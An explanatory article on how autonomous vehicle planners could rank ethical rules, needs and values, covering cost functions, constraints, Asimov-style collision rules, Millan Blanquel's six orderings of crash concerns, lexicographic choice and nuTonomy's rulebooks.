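# Rule-based and value-ranking ethics for autonomous vehicle decisions

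## How an autonomous vehicle decides, and where ethical rules can enter

An autonomous vehicle drives itself, within set conditions or everywhere, with no human ready to take over. Its software has to make decisions that a human driver makes by habit or reflex, such as how much room to leave a cyclist, how fast to pass a school, and which way to steer when a collision is unavoidable. Some researchers propose making these decisions by ranking needs, values, concerns or rules. When two of them conflict, the higher-ranked one takes priority.

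Much of the moral difficulty comes from choices that shift danger between the autonomous vehicle's occupants and other road users, meaning everyone outside it whom it could harm, including people in other vehicles. How far a ranking can govern these choices depends on how the driving software works and what information it has.

### From sensors to steering

Zoox (2026), Amazon's driverless taxi company, divides its driving software into five functions: localization, perception, prediction, planning and control. Other companies divide theirs differently, but this sequence is a good guide to what the software does.

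The vehicle first measures its surroundings. Cameras read signs and the colours of traffic lights, lidar measures shapes and distances with laser pulses, and radar measures speed and works through rain and fog. Localization compares these measurements with a map to find the vehicle's position. Perception uses the measurements to identify objects and assign each a class, position and speed, such as a pedestrian 22 metres ahead walking left to right. Prediction estimates how each object will move over the next few seconds.

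The planner is the part of the software that then compares possible paths and chooses one. Each option, such as braking in lane or swerving left, is called a manoeuvre. The control stage converts the chosen path into steering, braking and acceleration, and the cycle starts again. According to an older account in The Robot Report, Zoox's system predicted about eight seconds ahead and recalculated every tenth of a second. A planner on that schedule can revise its choice many times before the vehicle reaches a hazard.

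### What the planner has to work with

The planner receives estimates. Amazon Science's *How the Zoox robotaxi predicts everything everywhere all at once* describes the predictions that reach it as weighted, meaning that each possible future carries a likelihood. For a pedestrian at the kerb the list might run: 85% that she waits, 12% that she walks out, 3% that she runs. The planner has to pick one manoeuvre that is tolerable across all three. A common way to score the danger of a manoeuvre is to multiply the probability of each outcome by the severity of its harm and add up the results:

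risk = p₁ × h₁ + p₂ × h₂ + p₃ × h₃ + …

Here each p is a probability and each h a measure of harm. Both are guesses of varying quality.

An autonomous vehicle's software can be as unsure about what an object is as about how it will move. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (Chen, Chu and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical vehicle nearing a crosswalk at night, whose software cannot tell a pedestrian from a stationary object because of poor light and a partly blocked view. The vehicle reacts late and narrowly avoids a collision. In Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, an Uber test vehicle with a human safety driver aboard killed a pedestrian. According to the federal investigation, as recounted by Chen and colleagues, the software had detected her about six seconds before impact but kept changing its classification among "vehicle", "bicycle" and "unknown", and it never produced a reasonable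 plan to avoid her. A rule protecting pedestrians could have helped her only if it covered anything that might be a person, however the software had labelled it.

A planner cannot respond to a hazard that the vehicle's software fails to detect, however its priorities are ordered. For example, a recall report published by NHTSA (2026), the US road safety regulator, covers 105 Zoox robotaxis whose software may fail to detect and respond to heavy smoke, particularly at emergency scenes. Many details assumed in thought experiments, such as a stranger's age or the number of children in an oncoming car, are available to a planner only as weak guesses, if at all.

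### Constraints and cost functions

Planners commonly narrow their options with two devices. One is the constraint, a condition that an acceptable manoeuvre must meet. Suppose an autonomous vehicle comes up behind a cyclist on a two-lane street, and its constraint requires at least 1.5 metres of clearance when passing. Passing within the lane would leave only 0.9 metres, so the planner discards that manoeuvre, however much time it would save.

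Two manoeuvres remain: stay behind the cyclist, or cross the centre line and pass wide. Here a cost function can decide. It is a formula that adds up the weighted drawbacks of a manoeuvre, so that the planner can pick the lowest total. Let each second of delay cost one point, and let a collision cost some large number of points multiplied by its probability. With invented figures, the sums come out like this:

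| Manoeuvre | Delay | Chance of a collision | Total if a collision costs 5 million points | Total if a collision costs 20 million points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay behind | 12 seconds | 1 in 10 million | 12.5 | 14 |
| Cross the centre line | 1 second | 1 in 1 million | 6 | 21 |

The vehicle overtakes when the collision weight is 5 million points and waits when it is 20 million, even though the street, the cyclist and the probabilities are the same. No sensor can measure that weight. Engineers can also split the collision term in two, with one weight for harm to occupants and another for harm to other road users. Doubling only the occupant weight would make the planner accept more danger to people outside the vehicle in exchange for less danger to those inside.

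If someone sets the weights in a cost function badly, enough small conveniences can outweigh a serious risk. A constraint prevents this, but a set of constraints can rule out every manoeuvre. If the cyclist falls while a car approaches in the other lane, braking may no longer be enough, and swerving may break the rule about oncoming traffic. The software then has to violate one of its constraints, and ranking them is one way to decide in advance which to give up first.

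### Written rules and learned behaviour

Engineers can write a rule, such as "stop behind the line at a red light", for the software to apply wherever it fits. They can also train a neural network, a program with very many adjustable values, using examples of driving or a score for driving well, called a reward. The network can learn how much room to give a cyclist without anyone specifying the distance. Engineers then find out the distance by testing.

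Tesla has gone furthest in this direction. In *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*, the company's head of AI, Elluswamy (2026), described a single "end-to-end" network that turns camera video and a few other signals into steering and acceleration, without separate modules for perception, prediction and planning. He argued against written rules using the example of a puddle. A rule to avoid puddles can conflict with a rule to stay out of the oncoming lane, which creates what he called a "tiny trolley problem", after the thought experiment about diverting a runaway trolley from five people towards one. The right answer depends on whether a car is coming and whether the view is good enough to tell.

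In this example, ranking "stay out of the oncoming lane" above "avoid puddles" would settle the conflict, but the car would then drive through the water even when the oncoming lane is clearly empty. It would be better to rank the two paths by their risks than to rank the two rules.

Elluswamy has also argued, in remarks quoted by Teslarati, that networks trained on human data learn values in line with human ones. This is only partly true, because driving data record what people do, including speeding and passing cyclists too closely, and plenty of drivers would not defend their own habits. If engineers filter out the bad examples or add rewards to correct for them, those choices reflect the engineers' own moral judgement.

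Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Alphabet, uses learned models to generate paths and a separate system to check each path before the vehicle follows it. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes one component that fuses camera, lidar and radar signals for fast reactions, and a slower vision-language model that interprets unusual scenes, such as a burning vehicle beside a lane that is technically clear. Another component predicts what others will do and generates paths. Training in simulation uses rewards and penalties. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), the checking system tests each path against physical limits and traffic law, and acts as a backstop if a path breaks a limit or risks a collision. This system also uses AI, so it is more than a list of written rules, but people wrote the laws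 it applies.

A Waymo executive said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that the company tried pure end-to-end systems and found that they could not meet its safety standard at the scale at which it operates. Waymo and Tesla may still differ less than this suggests. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* classifies Waymo's system as a hybrid whose vision-language part closely resembles what Tesla describes. Zoox keeps its five functions and adds an independent collision check that has its own perception and can intervene against the planner's chosen path.

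In late 2026, Waymo and Tesla both rely on learned models to generate driving behaviour, and Waymo and Zoox both put a separate safety check behind the main system. Neither Waymo's two posts nor Zoox's safety case describes a ranking of ethical concerns. The closest thing is Zoox's target for releasing software. The company estimates how many miles its vehicles would drive per collision, injury and death, counting harm to occupants, pedestrians, cyclists, motorcyclists and people in other vehicles, and it requires a result significantly better than human drivers achieve. Zoox uses this target to decide whether a version of the software may go on the road, not to choose between manoeuvres while driving.

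Ethical rules could enter at several points. They can shape the examples and rewards before training, serve as constraints or weights in the planner, and be grounds for rejecting a path in a checking layer. A release target can also require harm to be both low in total and fairly distributed.

### Driverless services in late 2026

Autonomous vehicles are now common in some American cities. Waymo operated in 14 cities in September (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). It completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California alone that month, according to state regulator data (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). Tesla announced on December 2 that its robotaxis had passed 10 million miles, but Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, could not establish whether the figure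 includes supervised driving. The system Tesla sells to car owners, *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, needs an attentive human, so a car running it is not autonomous in the sense used here.

Waymo publishes the most detailed safety record. Through June 2026 its vehicles had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, in five metropolitan areas. They had 82% fewer injury crashes than the company's benchmark for human drivers, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injury or death (about 3, compared with 58 expected at the benchmark rate). They also had 93% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians, 86% fewer involving cyclists and 82% fewer involving motorcyclists. These figures include crashes regardless of who was at fault.

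Waymo did the analysis itself, but it used crash reports that federal rules require it to file, and outsiders can download the list. The human benchmark comes from police records for the same areas. Waymo adjusts it for where its cars drive and, for injury crashes, for the estimated 32% that are not reported to the police. The company concedes that no perfect comparison exists, and Quartz (2026) notes that the vehicles keep to urban roads mapped in advance. Because the differences are so large, these caveats weaken the case only slightly on the roads where Waymo's cars drive, but they matter more for predictions about other roads.

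Crashes that set off an airbag in the Waymo vehicle fell by 95%, while crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle fell by 82%. This gap does not show that the software favours its occupants. Nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, 88 of roughly 180, were front-to-rear collisions, in which the airbags tend to fire in the car behind. If Waymo's vehicles were mostly the ones in front, the gap would appear even if the planner gave occupants no priority.

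### Unavoidable collisions and everyday risk

Public debate about these vehicles has concentrated on unavoidable collisions, where every manoeuvre open to the planner ends in a crash. Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* gives a typical case in which a bicycle suddenly enters the vehicle's lane, and the vehicle can either hit it or swerve into oncoming traffic. Philosophers disagree about how much we can learn about real driving from such cases.

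An autonomous vehicle's driving also shifts risk between people when nobody crashes. A vehicle travelling between a lorry on its left and a cyclist on its right can move 30 centimetres either way. Moving left brings its occupants closer to the lorry, and moving right brings the vehicle closer to the cyclist. Following distance, speed past parked cars and the moment of braking also shift risk between people. Each choice changes someone's chance of injury by a tiny amount, but a fleet repeats these choices constantly. If each of those 1.5 million monthly rides in California passed ten cyclists, an extra injury risk of one in ten million per pass would injure about three more cyclists every two months.

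When a collision is unavoidable, a ranking has to order grave harms within a fraction of a second, using poor information. In everyday traffic, it has to limit the small risks one person may impose on another for a smoother or quicker trip. Engineers can take their time studying those limits and test them over millions of miles.

### Needs, values, virtues and three ethical theories

The proposals differ in whether they rank needs, values or virtues. A need is something a person requires to live, or to live decently, such as bodily safety, whether or not the person is thinking about it. A value is something people consider worth protecting or pursuing, such as fairness or freedom of movement, and reasonable people can hold different values. A virtue is a stable character trait that leads someone to act well, such as patience or care for others. Needs and values can be listed for software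 to consult, but it is less obvious how a virtue could be, since a patient driver shows patience across a whole journey and in ways that are hard to specify beforehand.

Behind these proposals stand three families of ethical theory, each with its own answer to the bicycle in the lane.

Under consequentialism, the right act is the one with the best outcome, so the vehicle should take the manoeuvre with the lowest expected harm, even if that means steering towards someone who was in no danger before.

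Under deontology, an act is right if it respects people's rights and the agent's duties, and some acts are wrong even when they would reduce total harm. The driver of the oncoming car has a right not to have danger steered towards him, and reducing total harm somewhat may not be enough to override it.

Under virtue ethics, the right act is what a person of good character would do in the circumstances. The focus is therefore on the seconds before the bicycle appeared, when a considerate driver would have seen the cyclist wobble and slowed down.

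Consequentialism fits naturally with a cost function and deontology with constraints, but each theory can also use the other method. An engineer can put a large penalty on violating someone's rights, or impose a strict speed limit purely because it saves lives. A ranking can also follow either theory. It might order harms from death down to scratched paint, based on outcomes, or put a duty such as "do not steer danger towards bystanders" first.

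## Which needs, values and concerns are ranked

The ranked items are ethical concerns, such as "do not harm people outside the vehicle". Each must specify whom or what it protects and what counts as a breach, as "do not hit a pedestrian" does. "Be fair to other road users" leaves both unclear until someone decides how to measure fairness, even if it is ranked first.

### Asimov's laws as an early model

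The best-known ranked rules for machines are the Three Laws of Robotics, which Isaac Asimov introduced in his 1942 short story "Runaround". Under the First Law, a robot must not injure a person or let someone come to harm by failing to act. Under the Second Law, it must obey people unless that would break the First. Under the Third Law, it must protect itself unless that would break either of the other two.

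Asimov wrote that these laws contained "just enough ambiguity" to supply new stories, as quoted in *Crashing Into the Unknown*, an article on the ethics and law of crash algorithms. Goodall's 2014 book chapter *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* describes how a vehicle about to crash might fail to brake, because braking would first injure its occupants by giving them whiplash. Almost anyone would accept whiplash to make a crash less severe, but the First Law does not distinguish between small and large harms.

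The First Law also gives no answer when every option harms someone. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Pavaloiu and Kose, 2017) describes a care robot whose elderly patient refuses to take his pills. Forcing him would harm him, and so would letting him skip the dose. An unavoidable collision poses the same problem, except that each option usually harms different people.

Gerdes and Thornton (2016), in *Implementable Ethics for Autonomous Vehicles*, rewrote Asimov's laws of robotics for cars. They replaced "harm" with "collision" because a vehicle can detect what it is about to hit much more reliably than it can predict injury. Their first rule is not to hit a pedestrian or cyclist. The second is not to hit another vehicle, unless avoiding it would break the first rule. The third is not to hit anything else, unless avoiding it would break either of the first two.

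This change also narrows the vehicle's duties. Asimov's First Law forbids a robot from standing by while someone comes to harm, so a car that followed it might have to drive into the path of a runaway lorry to shield strangers. The rewritten rules only require the car to avoid causing a collision itself. Gerdes and Thornton accept that their order will sometimes give a worse result overall, such as heavy property damage to spare a pedestrian a minor injury. They think society might tolerate this in return for a clear priority on human life.

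The two engineers considered adding a fourth rule, to obey traffic law unless that would break one of the other three, but had doubts because human drivers cross a double yellow line to get past a parked van, and other drivers expect them to. They therefore suggested treating traffic laws as costs to weigh, while keeping the collision rules as constraints. Stanford HAI later published a stricter view, in which the vehicle breaks traffic law only when it has to in order to avoid a collision.

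None of the rewritten rules mentions the vehicle's occupants, so a car that drove off a steep embankment to avoid a cyclist would be following the rules.

### Eight concerns in six orders

Millan Blanquel, Veres and Purshouse (2020), in *Ethical Considerations for a Decision Making System for Autonomous Vehicles*, put the occupants on the list and divided the people outside into groups. Their proposal is for collisions that the vehicle cannot avoid. They took the idea of ranked concerns from Dennis and colleagues, who had used it for an autonomous aircraft and drawn the concerns from the rules that pilots follow. Traffic codes differ between countries and do not always settle ethical questions, so Millan Blanquel and colleagues based their own concerns on who or what might come to harm:

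- **c1:** harm as few people as possible
- **c2:** do not harm the occupants
- **c3:** do not harm people outside the vehicle, meaning pedestrians and bystanders
- **c4:** keep the damage to any one person as small as possible
- **c5:** do not harm vehicles with people in them
- **c6:** do not harm children or incapacitated people inside the vehicle
- **c7:** do not harm animals
- **c8:** do not harm objects, such as walls, poles and empty cars

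c1 measures how many people the vehicle would harm, while c4 measures how badly the worst-off person would fare. Injuring two people who survive is therefore better under c4 than killing one.

The user would choose an ethical theory on a screen in the vehicle, and each theory puts the eight concerns in a different order:

| Rank | Utilitarianism | Distributive justice | Deontological | Kantian | Altruism | Ethical egoism |
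|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | c1 fewest people | c4 least damage | c3 people outside | c3 people outside | c3 people outside | c2 occupants |
| 2 | c4 least damage | c1 fewest people | c6 children inside | c1 fewest people | c2 occupants | c3 people outside |
| 3 | c2 occupants | c2 occupants | c1 fewest people | c2 occupants | c1 fewest people | c1 fewest people |
| 4 | c3 people outside | c3 people outside | c4 least damage | c4 least damage | c4 least damage | c4 least damage |
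| 5 | c5 occupied vehicles | c5 occupied vehicles | c2 occupants | c5 occupied vehicles | c5 occupied vehicles | c5 occupied vehicles |
| 6 | c6 children inside | c6 children inside | c5 occupied vehicles | c6 children inside | c6 children inside | c6 children inside |
| 7 | c7 animals | c7 animals | c7 animals | c7 animals | c7 animals | c7 animals |
| 8 | c8 objects | c8 objects | c8 objects | c8 objects | c8 objects | c8 objects |

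The three engineers define utilitarianism, a form of consequentialism, as approving whatever produces good for the most people, so they rank the number of people harmed first. Utilitarianism gives equal weight to people inside and outside the vehicle, and the engineers treat c2 and c3 as equal in their text, although their table places one above the other.

The distributive justice order comes from the philosopher John Rawls, who imagined people choosing rules without knowing which position in society they would occupy. Someone who could be either the pedestrian or the occupant would want the worst possible outcome to be as mild as possible, so c4 comes first. The text again treats c2 and c3 as equal.

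The deontological order depends on consent. A healthy adult who gets into an autonomous vehicle knows the risk of travelling in it and so has accepted that risk, but children and people too incapacitated to decide have not accepted it. The engineers therefore give equal priority to people outside the vehicle and vulnerable people inside it, and rank healthy adult occupants fifth.

The Kantian order is a second version of deontology, based on Immanuel Kant's principle that nobody may treat another person merely as a means to their own ends. Millan Blanquel and colleagues take this to rule out protecting the occupants by harming a pedestrian. Altruism also puts people outside the vehicle first, because an altruist cares for others even to their own detriment. Ethical egoism, the view that each person should rationally pursue their own good, swaps the top two concerns of the altruist order.

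Animals and objects come last in every column, and animals rank above objects because they can suffer. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Should a self-driving car ever run people over on purpose?*, the researcher Sütfeld asked whether a car that always puts people first may avoid a dog if doing so carries a tiny chance of mildly injuring someone. A strict ranking would forbid the car from avoiding the dog in that case.

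### Whether a list can express a theory

Suppose an autonomous vehicle with one adult occupant cannot stop in time. If it stays in its lane, it will break the legs of two pedestrians, and if it swerves into a wall, the occupant will die. Suppose also that the software applies each ranking lexicographically, so a lower concern counts only when the higher ones are tied.

The utilitarian order sends the vehicle into the wall because there is one person inside and two pedestrians outside. The deontological, Kantian and altruist orders do the same because the pedestrians are outside the vehicle. Only the distributive justice order keeps the vehicle in its lane, where everyone survives. Egoism would also keep it there, but the engineers do not allow it when the people outside outnumber those inside.

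The utilitarian result is the strangest of these. Most utilitarians would add up the harm, and two broken legs each is much less harm than a death. Ranking c1 and c4 can't reproduce this sum in either order. With c1 first, a death can count for less than two bruises, and with c4 first, a hundred broken legs can count for less than one death. A single concern, "cause the least total harm", would express the theory better, but the planner would then be using a cost function instead of a ranking.

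The Kantian column has a different weakness. The eight concerns describe who is harmed but not how the harm comes about, so they leave out the deontological distinction between failing to stop and steering danger towards a bystander. Millan Blanquel and colleagues report a similar distinction in criminal law, which may excuse hitting a person whom the crash would have harmed anyway, if this protects more people, but not swerving into an uninvolved passer-by on the pavement. They leave the distinction to a separate set of legal requirements that the vehicle must also meet, because the Kantian order cannot draw it alone.

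The altruist order fails to put others first when they are in other vehicles, because these people have a separate category, c5, which ranks below the vehicle's own occupants in all six orders. For example, a heavy driverless shuttle might have to either scrape a barrier and bruise its passengers or push a small car off the road. No pedestrians are near, so the options tie on c3 and the choice depends on c2. A shuttle using the altruist order protects its own passengers and pushes the car off the road, even though the person in that car is as much an "other" as a pedestrian is.

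Millan Blanquel and colleagues criticise utilitarianism for giving no answer when the vehicle can save either one occupant or one pedestrian. If c2 and c3 are equal, as they write in the text, their own utilitarian order gives no answer either. If a programmer follows their table instead, the vehicle saves the occupant, though nothing in utilitarianism supports that choice.

In her doctoral thesis, *Ethical decision system for autonomous vehicles in unavoidable accident scenarios*, Millan Blanquel (2021) dropped the deontological order, kept the other five and tested them in simulation. She notes that she developed the concerns from an engineering point of view and that they would benefit from wider discussion among philosophers. Her Kantian and altruist procedures turned out nearly identical, so a user's choice between them would make little difference to what the car does. Both first try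 to avoid pedestrians. If they cannot avoid them all, they hit as few as possible, and if they can, they choose the less severe crash.

The distributive justice order fits its theory best, because Rawls's idea already involves comparing worst outcomes. The other columns are rough summaries, and labeling them by what they protect first would be more accurate than labeling them by philosophical tradition.

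### Children in the vehicle and the limit on egoism

Only the deontological order ranks children inside the vehicle (c6) high, because only that order depends on consent. Millan Blanquel and colleagues consider age irrelevant for the other theories. Since c2 already covers every occupant, c6 could then affect the decision only in the rare case where every manoeuvre harms an occupant, the higher concerns are tied, and one manoeuvre would spare a child.

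The consent argument is reasonable for the vehicle's own passengers, but the engineers apply it inconsistently, because a child in the oncoming car has not consented either. They answer that the child's carers accepted the danger of travelling, and that finding out who is in another car would require the two vehicles to share private information. The privacy point is good, but the point about carers applies equally to a child inside the autonomous vehicle, whose parents also chose the trip, so it would remove the reason for having c6.

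Early in the paper, they describe choosing whom to hit by age or disability as discrimination that governments and engineering bodies prohibit. Concern c6, which protects children and incapacitated people, is also in tension with this position because it relies on the same characteristics, even if for a sympathetic reason. Millan Blanquel later wrote that her system makes no distinction between people, but she kept c6 on her list, in sixth place.

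The 2020 proposal allows egoism only when the number of people outside the vehicle equals the number of occupants, because nobody may value one life above two or more. That reason does not justify excluding egoism when the occupants outnumber the people outside, since protecting three occupants over one person outside does not put one life above several. The procedure in the 2021 thesis corrects this by allowing egoism whenever there are at least as many occupants as people outside. If there are more people outside, the vehicle avoids them instead.

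Even the corrected condition counts people but ignores how badly each would be hurt. If the options are bruising one occupant or killing one pedestrian, the numbers are equal, so an egoist vehicle could still kill the pedestrian. The condition also changes the ranking, because a limit on numbers that overrides the user's choice sits above c2. The order that governs the vehicle therefore begins with a version of c1.

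### Maslow's hierarchy as a source of rules

A designer could also start from what people need. In *A Theory of Human Motivation*, Maslow (1943) proposed five levels of need. Physiological needs such as food come first, followed by safety, love and belonging, esteem, and finally self-actualization, or fulfilling one's potential. In Maslow's account, a starving person thinks only of food. Once they eat regularly, safety becomes their main concern, and once they feel safe, they begin to miss friends and family.

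Maslow did not intend his hierarchy of needs as a strict ranking. He wrote that the order was "not nearly as rigid as we may have implied" and listed exceptions. Some people put creative work ahead of more basic needs, and martyrs give up everything for an ideal. A man may leave his job to keep his self-respect but, after starving for six months, be willing to take it back even if he loses that self-respect. Maslow also thought that people partly satisfy their needs at every level at once. He illustrated this with invented figures for an average citizen, from 85% for physiological needs and 70% for safety needs down to 10% for self-actualization.

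His theory describes what people want, not what a vehicle ought to do. It also ranks needs within one person, while a vehicle usually has to choose between people. It could explain why an occupant cares more about surviving than about arriving on time, but it cannot settle whether the occupant or a cyclist should survive. Illinois State University also describes the theory as highly influential but with "very limited empirical support".

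No published scheme appears to choose a vehicle's manoeuvres by ranking human needs. The nearest is a pyramid from Nordhoff, Hagenzieker and colleagues (2023), in *Instrument for the assessment of road user automated vehicle acceptance*. Its six levels are safety, trust, efficiency, comfort and pleasure, social influence, and well-being. The researchers built it from earlier studies and turned each level into questionnaire items to find out whether people inside and outside automated vehicles accept the vehicles. Colley, Pickl and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Social Context of Collaborative Driving*, used Maslow's social needs to design an in-car interface and tested it with 12 people.

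Robotics comes closer to basing decisions on needs, although the needs are the robot's. *Hierarchical Needs Based Self-Adaptive Framework For Cooperative Multi-Robot System* (2020) puts safety first, including the safety of people nearby, and energy and time second. This reverses Maslow's first two levels. The change is sensible because a robot with a low battery should not risk hitting someone to reach a charger, even though a hungry person may take risks to find food. *Needs-driven Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Cooperation in Rescue Missions* (2020) uses the same order for rescue robots, followed by the abilities a task requires, the needs of the team and, last, learning.

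A needs ranking for an autonomous vehicle might look like this. The list is an illustration constructed for this purpose, not a published proposal:

1. Life
2. Bodily safety
3. Lawful passage, meaning the use of the road as the law allows, such as taking one's turn at a crossing
4. Punctuality
5. Comfort

Suppose a pedestrian is waiting at a crossing where she has priority, and the vehicle's occupant is about to miss a train. If the vehicle drives on, she will only have to wait, and nobody will get hurt. The vehicle still stops, because her legal right to cross ranks above the occupant's punctuality.

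If another car is following closely, stopping adds a very small chance of a rear-end injury. Because bodily safety ranks above lawful passage, under a strict order the vehicle might never give way when another car is close behind it. Maslow's idea of partial satisfaction could fix this by treating bodily safety as satisfied once the risk falls below a stated level and then letting the next need decide, though someone would still have to choose that level.

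The ranking of needs can also change with the circumstances. Pavaloiu and Kose consider a badly wounded passenger whose life may depend on reaching hospital quickly. A four-minute delay that would only make a commuter late could be fatal for this passenger. The vehicle cannot rank the delay correctly unless someone tells it why the trip is urgent.

### What a vehicle can measure

Lists of harms, needs and values ask for different information, and a vehicle can supply some of it much better than the rest:

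| Item | Kind | What the planner needs to know | What the vehicle can find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not hit a pedestrian or cyclist | Harm | Type, position and path of each object | Most of it, with some errors |
| Harm the fewest people (c1) | Harm | How many people each manoeuvre would hurt | Pedestrians in view, but rarely everyone in other vehicles |
| Least damage to any one person (c4) | Harm | Each person's likely injuries | A rough estimate from speed, angle and crash statistics |
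| Protect children inside (c6) | Harm | Who is in each seat | A guess from a cabin camera, or what the user enters |
| Punctuality | Need | The deadline, and the cost of missing it | Arrival time, but the deadline only if the occupant gives it |
| Comfort | Need | How the ride feels | Acceleration and jolts, but not how people feel |
| Fairness | Value | How risk falls on each person, and which division is fair | An estimate of the risks, but not what is fair |

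Harms defined by the type of object are the easiest to use. Ease of use is the main argument for the collision rules of Gerdes and Thornton, who thought that the sensors of 2016 were already good enough to apply them, allowing for some mistakes in classification. The simulated vehicle in the 2021 thesis also used simple facts, such as the number of people inside and outside and the type of object on each side. Millan Blanquel had to assume that any pedestrian it hit would die, so c4 cannot distinguish a slow bump from a fatal impact, although it is meant to make such distinctions.

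Better sensors would not solve every problem. Gerdes and Thornton repeat Goodall's example of a vehicle that must hit one of two motorcyclists and can detect that only one is wearing a helmet. If it minimises injury, it will hit the rider with the helmet, who is more likely to survive. This would give riders a reason not to wear helmets. A rule that treats all motorcyclists alike uses less information and avoids this problem.

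Values are the hardest to list separately, because one manoeuvre can serve several of them. *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025) groups experts' reasons for driving decisions into thirteen categories. One expert connected environmental responsibility, adaptation to local culture and lower risk, all of which could justify the same cautious merge. Ranking these reasons would change what the vehicle did only if they conflicted, for example if local drivers expected a faster merge that carried more risk.

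Fairness may not belong on the same list as life and comfort. Maslow called justice and fairness preconditions for satisfying the basic needs rather than basic needs themselves, and thought people would defend them almost as strongly. A vehicle could treat fairness similarly, as a limit on how unevenly it may spread risk while pursuing everything on the list.

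## How a ranking selects a manoeuvre

A ranked list of ethical concerns cannot select a manoeuvre without a procedure for applying it. Millan Blanquel and colleagues (2020) ranked their eight concerns in six orders and wrote that the vehicle would choose the manoeuvre that "complies with the greatest number of the constraints". Taken literally, this makes the order irrelevant, because a manoeuvre that violates only the top concern would be chosen over one that violates the bottom two. The lexicographic rule is the most common method that does use the order, according to *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (Halder, Kiltz and colleagues, 2026).

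### The lexicographic rule

The name comes from dictionaries. "Abbot" comes before "able" because of the third letter, and the letters after that make no difference.

To apply the rule, give each manoeuvre m a list of scores r₁(m), r₂(m), …, rₙ(m), one for each item in the ranking, with the most important item first. Lower scores are better. Manoeuvre m beats manoeuvre m′ if there is a position k such that

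rᵢ(m) = rᵢ(m′) for every i < k, and rₖ(m) < rₖ(m′)

A planner can get the same result by elimination. It keeps the manoeuvres with the lowest score on the top item, then keeps those among them with the lowest score on the second item, and continues until one manoeuvre is left or it has used every item.

Suppose a pedestrian steps out in front of an autonomous vehicle with one occupant. The planner has three manoeuvres and estimates each person's risk of serious injury. The figures are invented:

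| Manoeuvre | Pedestrian's risk | Occupant's risk | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: brake in lane | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| B: swerve into a barrier | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| C: swerve into an empty parked car | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.09 |

A ranking that puts other road users first picks B, and one that puts occupants first picks A. Neither picks C, which has the lowest sum of the two risks. Compared with B, C raises the pedestrian's risk by 3 percentage points and cuts the occupant's by 11. Compared with A, it raises the occupant's risk by 3 points and cuts the pedestrian's by 35. Under the lexicographic rule, these larger reductions don't count because the top item has already settled the choice.

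The rule still has advantages. Nobody has to say how many minutes of delay are worth a given risk to a pedestrian, and no amount of comfort or speed can justify endangering someone. People can also debate the order without knowing anything about the software.

### Rulebooks

The lexicographic rule works only if every item ranks above or below every other. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues at nuTonomy, a self-driving company owned by Aptiv, relaxed this condition in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019). In their system, a rule is a score for how badly an outcome violates some requirement. A speed-limit rule might multiply the time the car spends above 45 km/h by how far it exceeds that limit. A rule about harming people might score the kinetic energy that a crash transfers to human bodies, so that the car still tries to slow down when it can no longer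 avoid hitting someone.

A rulebook is a set of such rules with priorities between some of them. Two rules can have equal rank, or they can be incomparable if nobody has said which matters more. One outcome is at least as good as another if, for every rule it violates more, it violates some higher-ranked rule less. If all the rules are strictly ranked from most to least important, this definition gives the lexicographic rule.

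If a rulebook leaves the pedestrian's safety and the occupant's safety incomparable, then A, B and C are incomparable too, because switching from any one of them to another makes one person safer and the other less safe. The rulebook would still rule out a fourth manoeuvre with risks of 0.06 and 0.05, because C is better for both people. Censi and colleagues consider it useful for a specification to leave such choices open, but a car has to choose a manoeuvre, so developers add priorities until the order is complete.

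The researchers had a car pass a stationary vehicle to show how much one added priority can matter. When they ranked clearance above lane-keeping, the car crossed the lane boundary to leave more room. When they reversed the ranking, it stayed in its lane and passed with less room.

Developers can also merge rules of equal rank into one, for example by adding their weighted scores. If they merged the two people's risks with equal weights, the planner would pick C. The rulebook then works as a ranking between levels and a cost function within each level.

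Censi and colleagues also tested an unavoidable collision. They gave their planner false information that two vehicles had appeared about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, approaching at 1 metre per second. The car was travelling at 9.5 metres per second and could brake only moderately. With a single rule that scored the speed of any collision, the planner swerved into the opposite lane, where it had more distance to slow down. The researchers then split this rule in two and gave priority to avoiding collisions that would be the car's fault over avoiding those caused by someone else. With this ranking, the planner stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle driving on the wrong side.

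The second ranking allows a faster impact to avoid blame. This has a moral justification, since the driver in the opposite lane had done nothing wrong, but a manufacturer worried about lawsuits would want the same ranking. A rulebook states the priority but not which of these reasons led to it.

nuTonomy's production software used about 15 rules at the time. The researchers estimated that covering all the driving rules of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, in roughly a dozen priority groups.

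### Planning for the least serious violation

When no available path satisfies every rule, minimum-violation planning looks for the path that breaks the rules least, taking their priorities into account. Halder and colleagues would use it only after an ordinary planner fails to find a path that complies with every rule. They also recommend that a remote operator or an automatic check approve the result, with a collision-free emergency manoeuvre as the fallback.

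In the main example, a broken-down vehicle is blocking the autonomous vehicle's lane. The ranking puts avoiding collisions first, making progress second and staying in lane third. A path that stays in lane without a collision makes little progress, so it ranks below three paths that cross the line to pass the broken-down vehicle. The best of these three returns to the lane afterwards.

The ranking alone could not have identified the winning path. Two of the passing paths go equally far over the line, but only one comes back. The two would tie if the lane rule scored only the greatest distance over the line, so Halder and colleagues use a score that combines how far the car strays with how long it stays there. Someone has to choose how to score every rule on a list, and that choice can change the manoeuvre as much as reordering the list would.

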